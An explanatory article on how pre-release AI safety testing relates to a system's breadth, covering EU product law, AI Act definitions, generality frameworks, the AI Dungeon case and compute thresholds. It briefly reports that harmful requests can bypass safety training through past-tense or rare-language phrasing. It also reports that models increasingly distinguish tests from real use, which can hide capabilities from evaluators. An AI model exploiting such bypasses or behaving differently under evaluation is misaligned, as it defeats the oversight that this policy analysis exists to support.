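# Matching pre-release safety testing to how broad an AI system's capabilities are

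## Why breadth matters when testing AI before release

Pre-release scrutiny means the tests, reviews, documents and outside access that developers arrange, or regulators require, before an AI model becomes available. The amount varies a great deal from model to model, and developers and regulators decide it partly by breadth, or generality, which is the range of distinct tasks a system can perform competently. A narrow system is one that its maker builds and presents for one task or a small family of tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives ranking web search results, classifying animal species and playing chess as examples. A general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT and its competitors, can do many distinct tasks competently.

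Breadth matters because safety testing has long started from a statement of what a product is for, and nobody can state briefly and completely what a general-purpose model is for.

### Testing a product against its purpose

The usual method, as in European product law, is for the maker to state what a product is for, work out what could go wrong in that use, and test for it before selling the product. The European Commission's handbook on these rules, the "Blue Guide", is not legally binding and, according to the accountancy body ICAEW (2022), applies mainly to goods such as machinery, toys, medical equipment and drones.

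The testing a medical device needs depends heavily on what its manufacturer says it is for. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), which governs medical devices, defines a device's intended purpose by what the manufacturer states on the label, in the instructions, in sales material and in the clinical evaluation. A company that sells a thermometer for taking body temperature has to show that it does this properly, but not how it behaves in an oven.

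The EU's AI Act adopted this idea with little change. Its definitions, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, again tie the intended purpose to the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. They also define an AI system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, so under a literal reading, a system without an intended purpose has no performance to measure.

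The method does allow for misuse. The AI Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. Product law also allows for changes to a product. The law firm Cooley (2022) summarises the Blue Guide's conditions for treating a modified product as new: someone has changed its original performance, purpose or type in a way that was not foreseen in the first risk assessment, the hazard has changed in kind or the risk has grown, and someone then supplies the product. Baker McKenzie's *Update of the content of the European Commission's Blue Guide* explains that such a product needs a new conformity assessment, the procedure for demonstrating that it meets the rules.

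*The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023), written when the AI Act was still a proposal, describes general product safety law as a safety net for AI systems outside the strictest categories. Authorities could recall such a system if it posed an unreasonable risk, but they would still judge whether the risk was unreasonable based on the system's intended purpose or foreseeable use.

### A transcriber and a chatbot

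To test a program that turns recorded speech into text, a tester sets aside some recordings that the developer did not use in training, each with a correct transcript, runs the program on them and counts the wrong words. If the developer sells the program for medical dictation, the recordings should be of doctors dictating. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, call this withheld material a holdout set and explain why the test works. The target is obvious because the developer trained the system towards it. The tester can limit the range of inputs. Another tester using the same recordings and counting method should also get the same result.

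Developers train a chatbot's underlying model largely to predict the next word in a text, which is not what customers want from it. People use chatbots to write children's stories, draft legal documents and debug software. Wang and colleagues point out that each use raises different worries: unsuitable content in the stories, invented facts or leaked client information in the legal documents, and insecure code in the software. No holdout set covers everything users might type, so testers measure general abilities such as reasoning, usually with sets of questions, and infer from the scores how the model will do at real work.

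Wang and colleagues consider that inference often tenuous, and a result reported by Bengio and colleagues supports their view. Researchers trained language models further to make them sound warm. The warm models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard tests as the more reliable versions.

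Lawmakers faced the same difficulty. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act*, observe that the Commission's original proposal relied heavily on intended purpose, although developers were building more and more systems without one. A provider can try to define the purpose narrowly. The AI Act attaches heavier duties to certain "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants, and Bertuzzi (2025), in *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden*, reported that some providers of general-purpose systems were excluding those uses in their acceptable-use policies to limit their exposure to those duties.

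The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), issued for consultation, would treat a system as intended for high-risk uses if its provider presents it as broadly applicable without consistently excluding those uses. Smith (2026) quotes the relevant passage in *A general intended purpose includes all high risk use cases by default*. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads it as in effect a presumption against broadly marketed systems. The rule may well stop providers from avoiding regulation with a line in the small print, but it helps testers less, because it leaves them with a purpose that amounts to "anything not excluded".

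### Models, systems and compute

Part of the trouble is that the intended purpose often belongs to a system, while the abilities belong to the model inside it. A *model* is the program that turns inputs into outputs, and most models today learn how to do so from data. A *system* combines one or more models with other components, such as a chat window, a content filter or web access. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system. A customer-service chatbot on a shop's website is a system with an intended purpose in the old sense, but the model underneath may also be able to write code and answer questions about chemistry.

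A *foundation model* is a general-purpose model designed to be adapted to many uses. One way to adapt it is *fine-tuning*, which means training the finished model further on a smaller set of examples. A hospital supplier, for example, might fine-tune a model on radiological images. Wang and colleagues note that whoever fine-tunes a model may not know how the original developer built it, and the developer may not know how, or for what purpose, others will fine-tune it. Tests on the foundation model before release therefore cannot cover every version that people will use.

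*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the *FLOP*, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimals. (FLOP per second is a different unit, which measures how fast a chip works.) Some rules use training compute as a *trigger*, the condition that brings a model under a given level of scrutiny. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that regulators can easily define and measure it. But training compute gives little direct information about what a model can do.

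A *dangerous capability* is an ability that could help cause severe harm, such as finding and exploiting software flaws or designing pathogens. Testing for these abilities can change how a company releases a model. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because pre-release testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

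### What scrutiny consists of, and what it costs

Capability tests, the most familiar component, usually take the form of benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a standard way of scoring. Testing even one subject can be expensive. *AutoformBench* (2026) covers advanced mathematics written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. Running nine models on its 341 tasks cost $125,606, or about $14,000 per model, and 62% of the money went on runs that failed. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that a single run of a popular coding benchmark now costs thousands of dollars for some models, even though the price of using AI has been falling. The cost grows when a tester needs several benchmarks, whereas the maker of a transcription system needs neither of these two.

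Adversarial testing, or red-teaming, means deliberately looking for inputs that make a system misbehave. Bengio and colleagues describe how a harmful request can get past a model's safety training when it is put in the past tense or in a language that is rare in the training data. A thorough red team would have to try each kind of harmful task in many wordings and several languages, so every task added to the list adds many new attempts.

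Expert review, in which specialists write the tasks or judge the answers, makes broad testing very expensive. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark covers 44 occupations. Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, estimated what it cost to build by assuming 30 tasks per occupation, five reviews of each task and 109 minutes per review. That comes to about 270 hours of skilled time per occupation, or $566,296 for all 44 at typical wages. They have low-to-medium confidence in the figure and think it is probably too low because it leaves out the time spent writing the tasks. The US Department of Labor's catalogue lists 1,016 occupations and 18,796 tasks. At the same cost per occupation, covering the whole catalogue would cost around $13 million, not including the cost of running any models.

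The supply of expert evaluators may limit testing more than money does. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that these evaluators need years of professional practice, so their numbers do not grow in proportion to spending.

Having AI models write the test questions is a cheaper way to get broad coverage. Wan and colleagues did this for 43 occupations at an estimated cost of less than $1,000, though they concede that GDPval's data are better. They also compared how ten models ranked on two samples of work activities, one that they could cover with real user conversations and one that they could not. The rankings were similar, with an average correlation of 0.86 on a scale where 1 means an identical order. So if the aim is to rank models on ordinary work, a sample of tasks may be enough, and cost need not rise in proportion to breadth. But a sample can easily miss a rare and dangerous ability.

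The remaining components are outside access and documentation. Outside access lets people who don't work for the developer test the model. Bengio and colleagues note that external red teams often have limited access but can find things that internal teams miss. A model that touches on medicine, finance and computer security needs outside testers from each of those fields. Documentation includes the *model card*, which describes a model's purpose, training data, test results and safety features. The card can be short for a transcriber, but for a general-purpose model, each additional use adds results and limits to record.

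### Breadth, performance and danger

People often confuse three questions about a system: how many things it can do, how well it does them, and how much harm any one of them could cause. The word "capabilities" makes them easy to confuse, since the glossary by Bengio and colleagues defines it as both the tasks something can perform and how competently it performs them.

An AI system's breadth, skill and potential for harm can vary independently. A chess program may beat every human player but be unable to do anything else, and it is hard to see how it could hurt anyone. A small chatbot may attempt almost any request and do most of them badly. A program that only finds and exploits software flaws is about as narrow as the chess program, but could do far more damage than the chatbot.

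Breadth affects danger indirectly. The AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Each additional task a model can do raises that probability, because the task might be dangerous. Breadth can also make a failure more widespread because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, a single fault in a model that powers applications in many sectors can reach all of them. Performance matters too, because an attacker gains little from a model that is bad at the harmful task. But a broad model's performance varies by task, so no single rating can describe it. Early in 2026, leading systems could answer expert-level science questions but still struggled to count the objects in a picture.

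### Two kinds of error

Someone who sets scrutiny by breadth can err in either direction. One error is to test a harmless narrow tool as if it were general. The maker of a transcription tool would pay a red team to test whether it gives advice on pathogens, taking up the time of experts whom other developers need more. Proxies for breadth can cause the same error. Wang and colleagues give the example of a compute threshold that covers climate models, which are benign but need enormous amounts of calculation.

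The opposite error is to under-test a system that can do more than its label indicates. A company can build its transcriber on top of a general-purpose model. The label then describes only what the customer sees on the screen, and tests based on it may miss the model's other capabilities. Lighter rules for narrow systems would also give makers a reason to present their products as narrow. Wang and colleagues recall that when EU law singled out crops altered with recombinant DNA technology, seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations, and got commercially similar crops that fell outside the rule.

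Needless testing is easier to notice than a missed ability. Makers bear the cost of needless testing and will probably complain about it, while a missed ability may stay hidden until someone uses it. Testers who trust a label that calls a system narrow have no reason to look for other abilities. Bengio and colleagues warn that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so testers may miss a dangerous capability even when they are looking for it.

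## What makes a system narrow or general

A tester who does not want to rely on a product's label needs another way to decide whether the product is narrow. Researchers and lawmakers have proposed several, many of them while the EU was drafting the AI Act, but the proposals lead to different answers even for fairly ordinary products.

### What a system is for, and what it can do

The definition closest to product law is based on purpose. Mozilla (2022) described general-purpose systems as ones "provided without a specific intended purpose", which can serve many purposes, including some that the provider never foresaw. A regulator can apply this definition by reading the provider's documents, without running the system. That takes little work, but it lets the provider largely decide whether its system counts as general-purpose.

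EU governments tried to be more specific in the draft AI Act they adopted in December 2022. It covered systems that the provider intended for "generally applicable functions", such as speech recognition and translation. Under that wording, a medical transcription program would be general-purpose because it recognises speech. Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin (2023), in *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems*, warn that the draft could even cover linear regression, which fits a line to data points. They cite a survey of EU start-ups in which 45% said their systems were general-purpose under the draft and another 13% were not sure.

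Defining breadth by ability avoids this result. *The European Union could rethink its definition of General Purpose AI Systems* proposes calling a system general-purpose if it can do a range of distinct tasks, perhaps after some adaptation, including tasks that nobody specifically trained it for. The transcriber is narrow by this test, however many industries buy it. The same article distinguishes a general-purpose system from a bundle of fixed-purpose programs sold as one product. An old-fashioned voice assistant with one program for setting timers and another for reading out the weather would be a bundle, and a tester could check its programs one at a time.

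Wang and colleagues look instead at how the developer trained the model. For a task-specific system, the developer starts with a task and collects examples with the right answers, such as recordings with transcripts. For a general-purpose model, the developer uses *self-supervision*, in which the answers come from the training data itself, as in next-word prediction. In learning to predict words, the model builds an internal representation of language that is useful for many other tasks. Wang and colleagues therefore treat a general-purpose model as general-purpose even after fine-tuning for a single prediction task, since fine-tuning only modifies a model that already works. Their test is convenient because the developer can apply it before anyone runs an evaluation. However, it is imperfect evidence of breadth, and they acknowledge that developers also use self-supervision to build some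 task-specific systems.

### Counting tasks

Uuk and colleagues think the rival definitions all depend on the idea of "distinct tasks", and they examine four ways of applying it. The most obvious is quantity, the number of tasks a system can do.

Uuk and colleagues take this approach from a 2022 proposal by Moës, published by the think tank The Future Society. Moës wanted the EU to run a standard test of generality and, as a stopgap, suggested treating a system as general-purpose if one could reasonably foresee it doing a broad range of tasks, for example ten or more, from an official EU list without substantial modification. No such list exists, so Uuk and colleagues looked for substitutes. One is O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. The edition they used has about 19,500 task statements and a shorter list of about 300 "intermediate work activities", such as analysing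 data or coaching. Another is BIG-bench, a set of 213 test tasks for language models, which can't be used to assess a system that handles only images.

With a fixed list of tasks and a cut-off, a provider can work out in advance whether its product counts as narrow or general. But a provider can also design the product to stay just below the cut-off, as Uuk and colleagues warn, and somebody would have to keep adding tasks as new products appeared. The entries also overlap. For example, O\*NET counts recommending economic policies and advising on economic policies as two tasks.

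The deeper problem behind the overlap is that the number of tasks depends on how finely someone describes them. O\*NET has about 65 task statements for every intermediate activity. A face-recognition program that can only check people's identities might perform a single activity on the shorter list. On the longer list of task statements, the same program could perform more than ten tasks if there are separate entries for border officers, security guards, bank clerks and others who check identities.

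*A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) considers the widest and narrowest ways to describe what a system does. If a social media platform uses a language model to translate messages, one could describe the model's use as social media, as translation, or as predicting the next *token* (a word or part of a word). Under the widest description, the model looks very general, but so does a JSON serialiser, a small routine that converts a program's data into a standard text format for other programs to read. A huge range of software uses one, so by this reasoning it is more general than the language model. Under the narrowest description, the language model only predicts the next token.

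Weighting tasks by their economic value does not give a good measure of generality. El-Mhamdi and colleagues mention a leaked document in which OpenAI and Microsoft defined a general system as one that brings in hundreds of billions of dollars. They observe that, by that standard, BlackRock's investment software Aladdin, which managed $21.6 trillion of assets in 2020, should count as much more general than a language model.

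*Extended Intelligence* (2022) considers a mathematical rule that treats two tasks as distinct if the mathematical description of one does not reduce to that of the other. However, many different tasks have the same description. Sorting photographs of moles into harmless and suspicious is formally the same as sorting photographs of apples into sound and bruised, since both mean giving an image one of two labels. Telling them apart requires describing the context as well, and someone must again decide how much detail to include.

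El-Mhamdi and colleagues, who argue for specialised systems, judge how specialised a system is by counting the tasks that outside users can ask it to perform, roughly the functions it offers them. They concede that this is not fully rigorous, because some functions are broader than others. A language model that offers only the function "continue this text" could count as specialised, unless the function must also be well specified, as they require.

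Counting tasks has some use, because testers who agree on a list can compare two systems on it, and a current chatbot will pass ten tasks on any sensible list. The choice of list matters most for products between narrow and general, but those are also the products for which a regulator most needs a rule.

### Performance, adaptability and emergence

Counting tasks also requires deciding how well a system must do a task for it to count. Uuk and colleagues give the example of a rudimentary autocomplete program, which could in theory complete a complex report but would do it badly. Their performance approach uses benchmarks to count only the tasks that a system does reasonably well. This avoids classing weak systems as general just because they attempt everything, and regulators could use many existing benchmarks for text, sound and video. They would still have to choose the measures and the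 pass mark, and a developer might misrepresent its system's abilities to stay below that mark. *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models* combines such benchmark scores into a single measure of generality.

A system's breadth depends on the pass mark as well as on its performance. If *s*(*i*) is the system's score on task *i*, its breadth at pass mark *t* is the number of tasks for which *s*(*i*) ≥ *t*. Raising *t* can only reduce this number or leave it unchanged, so a system may be general at a low pass mark and narrow at a high one.

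Adaptability is how easily a system takes on new tasks. A face-recognition program works only on images, and it can recognise other objects only to the extent that its training covered them. A general-purpose model may learn to sort a new kind of object after some fine-tuning, or from a description and a few examples in the prompt. Researchers call performance *few-shot* when the model is given a few examples in the prompt, and *zero-shot* when it has had no examples and no training on the task.

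To apply the criterion, a tester would give the model a task it wasn't built for and see how well it does. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli and colleagues (2022) had language models predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend, a task they think nobody should give to a language model. They gave the models a few examples and short written descriptions based on records of defendants in Broward County, Florida. The largest model was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS, a program built for the purpose that uses 137 facts about each defendant. Neither is reliable, and both had racially skewed errors, but the general model came close to the specialised one without any training for the task.

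This approach works for many kinds of AI, and it can reveal abilities that a provider has not advertised. But adaptability is a matter of degree. Wang and colleagues note that developers can adapt even a task-specific model to a related task with a little new data, although they usually find it simpler to build another model. A regulator would therefore have to say how much adaptation is too much. The result also depends on the tester's skill. Uuk and colleagues mention that researchers got better zero-shot answers just by adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. Failure also doesn't prove that a system is narrow, because some systems without a fixed purpose cannot take on new tasks in this way.

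Emergence means that larger models have an ability that smaller models of the same design lack. Ganguli and colleagues give the example of three-digit addition in GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI trained in several sizes. Size is usually measured in *parameters*, the values adjusted during training. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion version got 8%, and the 175-billion version got 80%. Gopher, a DeepMind model, showed a similar jump on a multiple-choice test where guessing would score 25%. Versions below 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, and the 280-billion version scored 60%.

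Uuk and colleagues consider emergence relevant because a developer cannot confine a system to a fixed set of tasks if it may have abilities that nobody has noticed. They also think emergence is a poor test on its own. Observed emergence is good evidence that a system is general, but a tester who has seen none cannot conclude that the system is narrow, and most of the examples known in 2023 came from language models. Testing for emergence also requires comparing models of several sizes, and a regulator may have only the finished product.

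One proposal is to set a threshold for each of the four approaches and treat a system as general-purpose if it passes any one of them. A developer could then not avoid the label by deliberately failing a single test. But one badly chosen threshold could make a narrow tool count as general, so the rule still needs a good task list.

### Two columns or five levels

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris et al., 2023) separates breadth from performance in classifying progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most mental work. Its table has a column for narrow systems, which do a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and one for general systems, which do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The rows give levels of performance. Level 1 is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled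 person, levels 2 to 4 correspond to the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and a level 5 system outperforms everyone. A general system's level is the highest one it meets or exceeds on most tasks.

AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional structure of a protein, is at level 5 in the narrow column. ChatGPT, as it was in September 2023, is at level 1 in the general column. The best language models of that time also appear in the narrow column, at level 2, for some tasks, such as short essays and simple coding. The models appear in both columns because they met the pass mark set by an unskilled person across a wide range of tasks, but met the one set by a skilled person on only some of them.

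Morris and colleagues do not say which tasks make up the general column or what proportion of them a system must master, and they hesitate to set a figure such as 90%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that the link between percentiles and levels needs to be specified further, and that there is no fixed procedure for revising the levels. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) builds on the framework by proposing a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities that tests should cover.

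Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object to the two columns. They write about *agents*, AI systems that pursue goals with limited supervision, and argue that generality comes in degrees. To forecast an agent's impact, one needs to know how narrow or how general it is. Apart from a zero level for systems that can do nothing, they propose five levels:

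- **G.1:** the agent masters one task, such as a single game, and cannot transfer its ability even to closely related ones.
- **G.2:** it masters a family of closely related tasks, such as board games.
- **G.3:** it works successfully in several domains that call for different abilities, such as language and logic.
- **G.4:** it works successfully in the majority of human cognitive domains.
- **G.5:** it can do every human cognitive task.

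AlphaGo, which plays only Go, is at G.1, and ChatGPT-3.5 is at G.3. A program that had mastered a dozen board games would be in the same narrow column as AlphaGo in the older table, but here it would be one level higher.

Lassiter and Bent (2026) repeat the criticism in their survey of the field, *Defining AI Agents*. It seems fair to the table but less fair to the definition behind it, because Morris and colleagues define generality as the *range* of tasks on which a system reaches a given standard, and a range can be larger or smaller. Other researchers have also wanted finer divisions. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a "Broad" column between the narrow and general ones. One definition collected in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) replaces the columns with a "multidimensional scorecard" that covers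 things such as topics, languages and how well a system follows instructions.

Levels are more informative than columns, but they do not solve the task-counting problem. Someone still has to decide what a domain is and when two tasks are closely related. For example, Bengio and colleagues count models that predict the structures of diverse classes of molecules as general-purpose, because people can adapt them to a variety of tasks. Morris and colleagues, however, call AlphaFold narrow because it performs a single task. A model that handles many kinds of molecule would probably belong at G.2, which describes it better than either "narrow" or "general". But a regulator who imposes duties on only some models would still have to decide whether G.2 is above or below the cutoff.

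### AI Dungeon

In Latitude's text adventure game AI Dungeon, the player types what a character does, and a language model writes what happens next. Latitude got early access to GPT-3, and by August 2020 players could pay $10 a month for a version that used it, according to Publishers Weekly's *AI Storytelling Game May Expand Publishing's Horizons* (2020). Latitude had fine-tuned the model for fantasy role-playing, but Ganguli and colleagues report that players with the right inputs could get it to discuss any topic. In their view, a product apparently designed for one purpose had the full range of GPT-3's capabilities.

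"Full range" may be slightly too strong. Nick Walton, the game's creator, called it a poor test of GPT-3's abilities in general (nickwalton00, 2020). Besides fine-tuning the model, Latitude had chosen settings to suit its stories and cut off some of the output. The first response to any custom prompt came from GPT-2, an older and weaker model. Players could therefore use GPT-3 for a broad range of tasks, though perhaps not always at its full performance.

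The table applies each definition to the GPT-3 version of AI Dungeon. Uuk and colleagues use the game as an example for adaptability, but the other verdicts are inferences from the definitions.

| Definition | Is AI Dungeon narrow? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose (Mozilla) | Yes | Latitude provides it for interactive stories |
| Functions offered to users (El-Mhamdi and colleagues) | Arguably | It offers one function, continuing a story, but that function accepts any text |
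| Training method (Wang and colleagues) | No | A general-purpose model stays general-purpose after fine-tuning |
| Quantity, with Moës's cut-off | Probably not | Players can get many kinds of task out of it without modifying it |
| Performance | Depends on the pass mark | Latitude's changes may have made it worse at tasks other than stories |
| Adaptability | No | Players redirected it with prompts alone |
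| Emergence | No | The model inside has abilities that its smaller versions lacked |
| Two columns (Morris and colleagues) | Probably not | They go by what a system can do, whatever its maker deploys it for |
| Five levels (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel) | No, probably G.3 | It can work in several unrelated domains |

The definition by purpose gives the clearest "yes", but it ignores the model inside the game. Judging the game by that model alone could be the opposite mistake, because a company may really have restricted what users can reach. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel make a related point about agents, that the same underlying model can have a very different profile depending on its environment and tools. A tester therefore has to test the restrictions rather than just give the game GPT-3's rating. According to Walton, Latitude had put GPT-2 in front to prevent "backdoor access" to OpenAI's model,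 but this safeguard covered only the first response.

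## The European Union's legal test for a general-purpose model

The AI Act that the EU adopted in 2024 defines a general-purpose model by its abilities. Article 3(63) covers a model that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and can become part of many different systems. The definition does not mention intended purpose, or the "generally applicable functions" of the 2022 draft.

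Lawmakers did not specify how to count tasks or how well a model must perform them. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore start with training compute and the kind of output a model produces. Tasks matter mainly when those two criteria seem to give the wrong result.

### The conditions in Article 3(63)

This definition applies to models. The Act separately defines a general-purpose *system* as one that is based on a general-purpose model and can serve a variety of purposes. Latitude's decision to offer GPT-3 as a game would therefore not affect whether GPT-3 itself was general-purpose. AI Dungeon would need its own assessment, and the fact that players got it to discuss any topic would be good evidence that it was a general-purpose system.

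Article 3(63) mentions training on a large amount of data "using self-supervision at scale", but only as an example, since the phrase begins with "including where". ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems* also lists unsupervised learning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, as typical methods. (A recital is an explanatory paragraph at the start of an EU law.) So the training method that Wang and colleagues use to recognise general-purpose models is evidence of generality under the Act, but not a requirement.

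*General-purpose AI models*, a guide from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, lists "significant generality" and competence at a wide range of distinct tasks separately, but it is hard to think of a model that would meet only one of these conditions. Recital 98 treats a model as meeting both if it has at least a billion parameters and its developer trained it on a large amount of data with self-supervision at scale. Recital 99 gives large generative models as a typical example, because they can flexibly produce text, audio, images or video for many different tasks. The Act's requirement that a model perform tasks "competently" resembles the performance approach of Uuk and colleagues, except that the Act sets no pass mark.

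The integration condition probably excludes very few models. A weather model could go into farming software, flight-planning tools and a phone app while only forecasting the weather.

The definition applies regardless of how the provider places the model on the market. The European Commission's examples include a download, a chatbot on a website and a mobile app. A company therefore can't take a broad model outside the definition by offering it only inside a transcription app.

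Article 3(63) excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Under Recital 97, this exception no longer applies once the developer places the model on the market. The exception may also be narrow, because the Commission counts a model as placed on the market when a company uses it in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU.

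### The Commission's rule of thumb

The European Commission wanted conditions that are simple to check, since many companies have to work out whether the rules apply to them. It decided that it could not feasibly list the abilities and tasks that make a model general-purpose, which is the difficulty that Uuk and colleagues met with O\*NET and BIG-bench. It offers an "indicative criterion" with two parts:

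- the model's training compute is greater than 10²³ FLOP, and
- the model can generate language (as text or audio), images from text, or video from text.

Text includes computer code here, and audio includes speech.

A compute threshold has a practical advantage over the threshold of a billion parameters in recital 98. Models of the same size can be trained on very different amounts of data, so a rule based on size would need another threshold for data. Training compute is usually proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples, so one threshold covers both. The Commission still calls compute an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities, and may later take benchmarks into account.

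The draft threshold was ten times lower, at 10²² FLOP, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final versions. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, asked for comments on the draft in April 2025 in its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025). The Commission had based its thinking on models with roughly a billion parameters, several of which took less than 10²³ FLOP to train. It dropped those models as unrepresentative of what the Act should cover after noticing that academic groups and research non-profits had trained them purely for research. In the final list, seven of the eight reference models are at or above 10²³ FLOP.

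This is a reasonable way to find out what commercial developers do, but it is weak evidence about how broad a model's capabilities are. Nothing in the explanation suggests that the smaller research models could do fewer tasks than commercial models trained with the same compute.

The choice of outputs has a clearer connection to breadth. The Commission argues that models generating language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other type of output brings such a wide range of abilities. It accepts that image and video generators usually have a narrower range, but includes them because they can produce many kinds of visual content, which can serve a wide range of tasks. Like any count of tasks, that last argument depends on how finely one describes the tasks.

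In exceptional cases, a model that meets the criterion is not general-purpose because it lacks significant generality or cannot competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and a model that does not meet it is general-purpose because it has that generality and competence. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a provider would be unwise to ignore the compute figure.

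### Large models that still count as narrow

The European Commission illustrates the exceptions with several imaginary models, each trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the threshold. It treats every model in the table as outside the definition, provided the model can competently do only the tasks shown.

| What the developer trained the model to do | Does it meet the criterion? | Why |
|---|---|---|
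| Transcribe speech | Yes | It generates text |
| Read text aloud | Yes | It generates speech |
| Increase the resolution of images, or fill in missing parts | Yes, according to the Commission | It generates images |
| Make music from prompts and lyrics | Yes | Sung lyrics count as speech |
| Make sound effects | Yes | It can also produce speech, though of low quality |
| Play chess or video games | No | It generates none of the listed outputs |
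| Model weather or physical systems | No | It generates none of the listed outputs |

The image examples don't quite fit the rule. The criterion covers models that generate images *from text*, while a program that sharpens a photograph starts from an image. Read literally, the criterion already excludes such a program, so no exception is needed. The result is the same either way, but a provider with a less obviously narrow image editor might want to know which reading is right.

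The Commission comes closest to setting a threshold for competence in its example of a sound-effects model. The model can produce speech, but the speech does not stay consistent over even a brief conversation, so the Commission does not count it as a further task the model performs competently. If the ability to produce words were enough, the model would be general-purpose.

The game example may cover models at different levels of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, but none of them meets the criterion because they don't generate text. Models for scientific data, probably including the protein model ESM3, also tend to miss it because of their output. Any of these models would be general-purpose in EU law only if someone showed that it was broad despite missing the criterion.

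The criterion indicates that the transcriber is a general-purpose model. To conclude otherwise, the provider needs grounds to think that the model can do no other task competently. That is fairly easy if the provider trained it from scratch on recordings and transcripts, but much harder if it was built from a language model, since the earlier abilities may remain. The Commission does not prescribe a test or a number of tasks for this assessment, and the provider can make it without asking for approval.

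### Calculating training compute

For a large language model of the usual design, the European Commission gives this approximation:

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

*C* is the training compute in FLOP, *P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. The 6 is approximately the number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. The formula is for *dense* models, which use all their parameters for every token.

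One of the Commission's reference models has 3.8 billion parameters, and its developer trained it on 3.3 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.8 × 10⁹) × (3.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP

This is about three-quarters of the threshold. With about 4.4 trillion tokens, the same model would have reached it.

Another reference model has only 600 million parameters, but its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, which gives about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. This puts it above the threshold, while a model more than six times its size, with well over a billion parameters, is below. The criterion has moved so far from the billion-parameter mark in recital 98 that it can give the opposite result.

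*D* counts repeated material each time the model is trained on it. The developer of a third language model had only 61 billion tokens but trained the model on them 164 times, so the Commission puts *D* at about 10 trillion.

A provider can instead calculate compute from the hardware:

*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*

Here *N* is the number of chips, *L* is the number of seconds they run, *H* is the maximum number of operations each can do per second, and *U* is the share of that maximum they achieve. An image generator in the list took 200,000 chip-hours, or 7.2 × 10⁸ chip-seconds. The Commission assumes a maximum of 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second and 50% utilisation, which gives 1.08 × 10²³ FLOP, and rounds this to 10²³. At 45% utilisation, the result would have been 9.7 × 10²² FLOP, below the threshold.

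Providers may estimate compute with any method they believe is accurate to within 30%. This margin is much larger than the gap between the image generator's estimated compute and the threshold. The model with 3.8 billion parameters would stay just below the threshold even if its true compute were 30% above the estimate.

### From general-purpose to systemic risk

The heaviest duties apply to what the Act calls general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models or others with an equivalent impact. Its examples include making it easier to develop chemical or biological weapons, and losing control of an autonomous model.

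A model is classed as having systemic risk if it is general-purpose under Article 3(63) and has either "high-impact capabilities" or an equivalent impact. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes a model has them when its training compute is greater than 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundred times the Commission's threshold for a general-purpose model. The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

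But a model must still be general-purpose to be designated. The European Commission's text of Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. A narrow model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP therefore cannot be classified as a model with systemic risk, even if its one capability is extremely dangerous. Other laws may apply to it, but the Act's duties to evaluate a model for systemic risk do not.

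The European Commission also treats the level that counts as high-impact capabilities as changing, because the most advanced models keep changing. It can revise the 10²⁵ threshold and add benchmarks to reflect better algorithms or more efficient hardware. These revisions matter because better training methods can give a model the same abilities with less compute.

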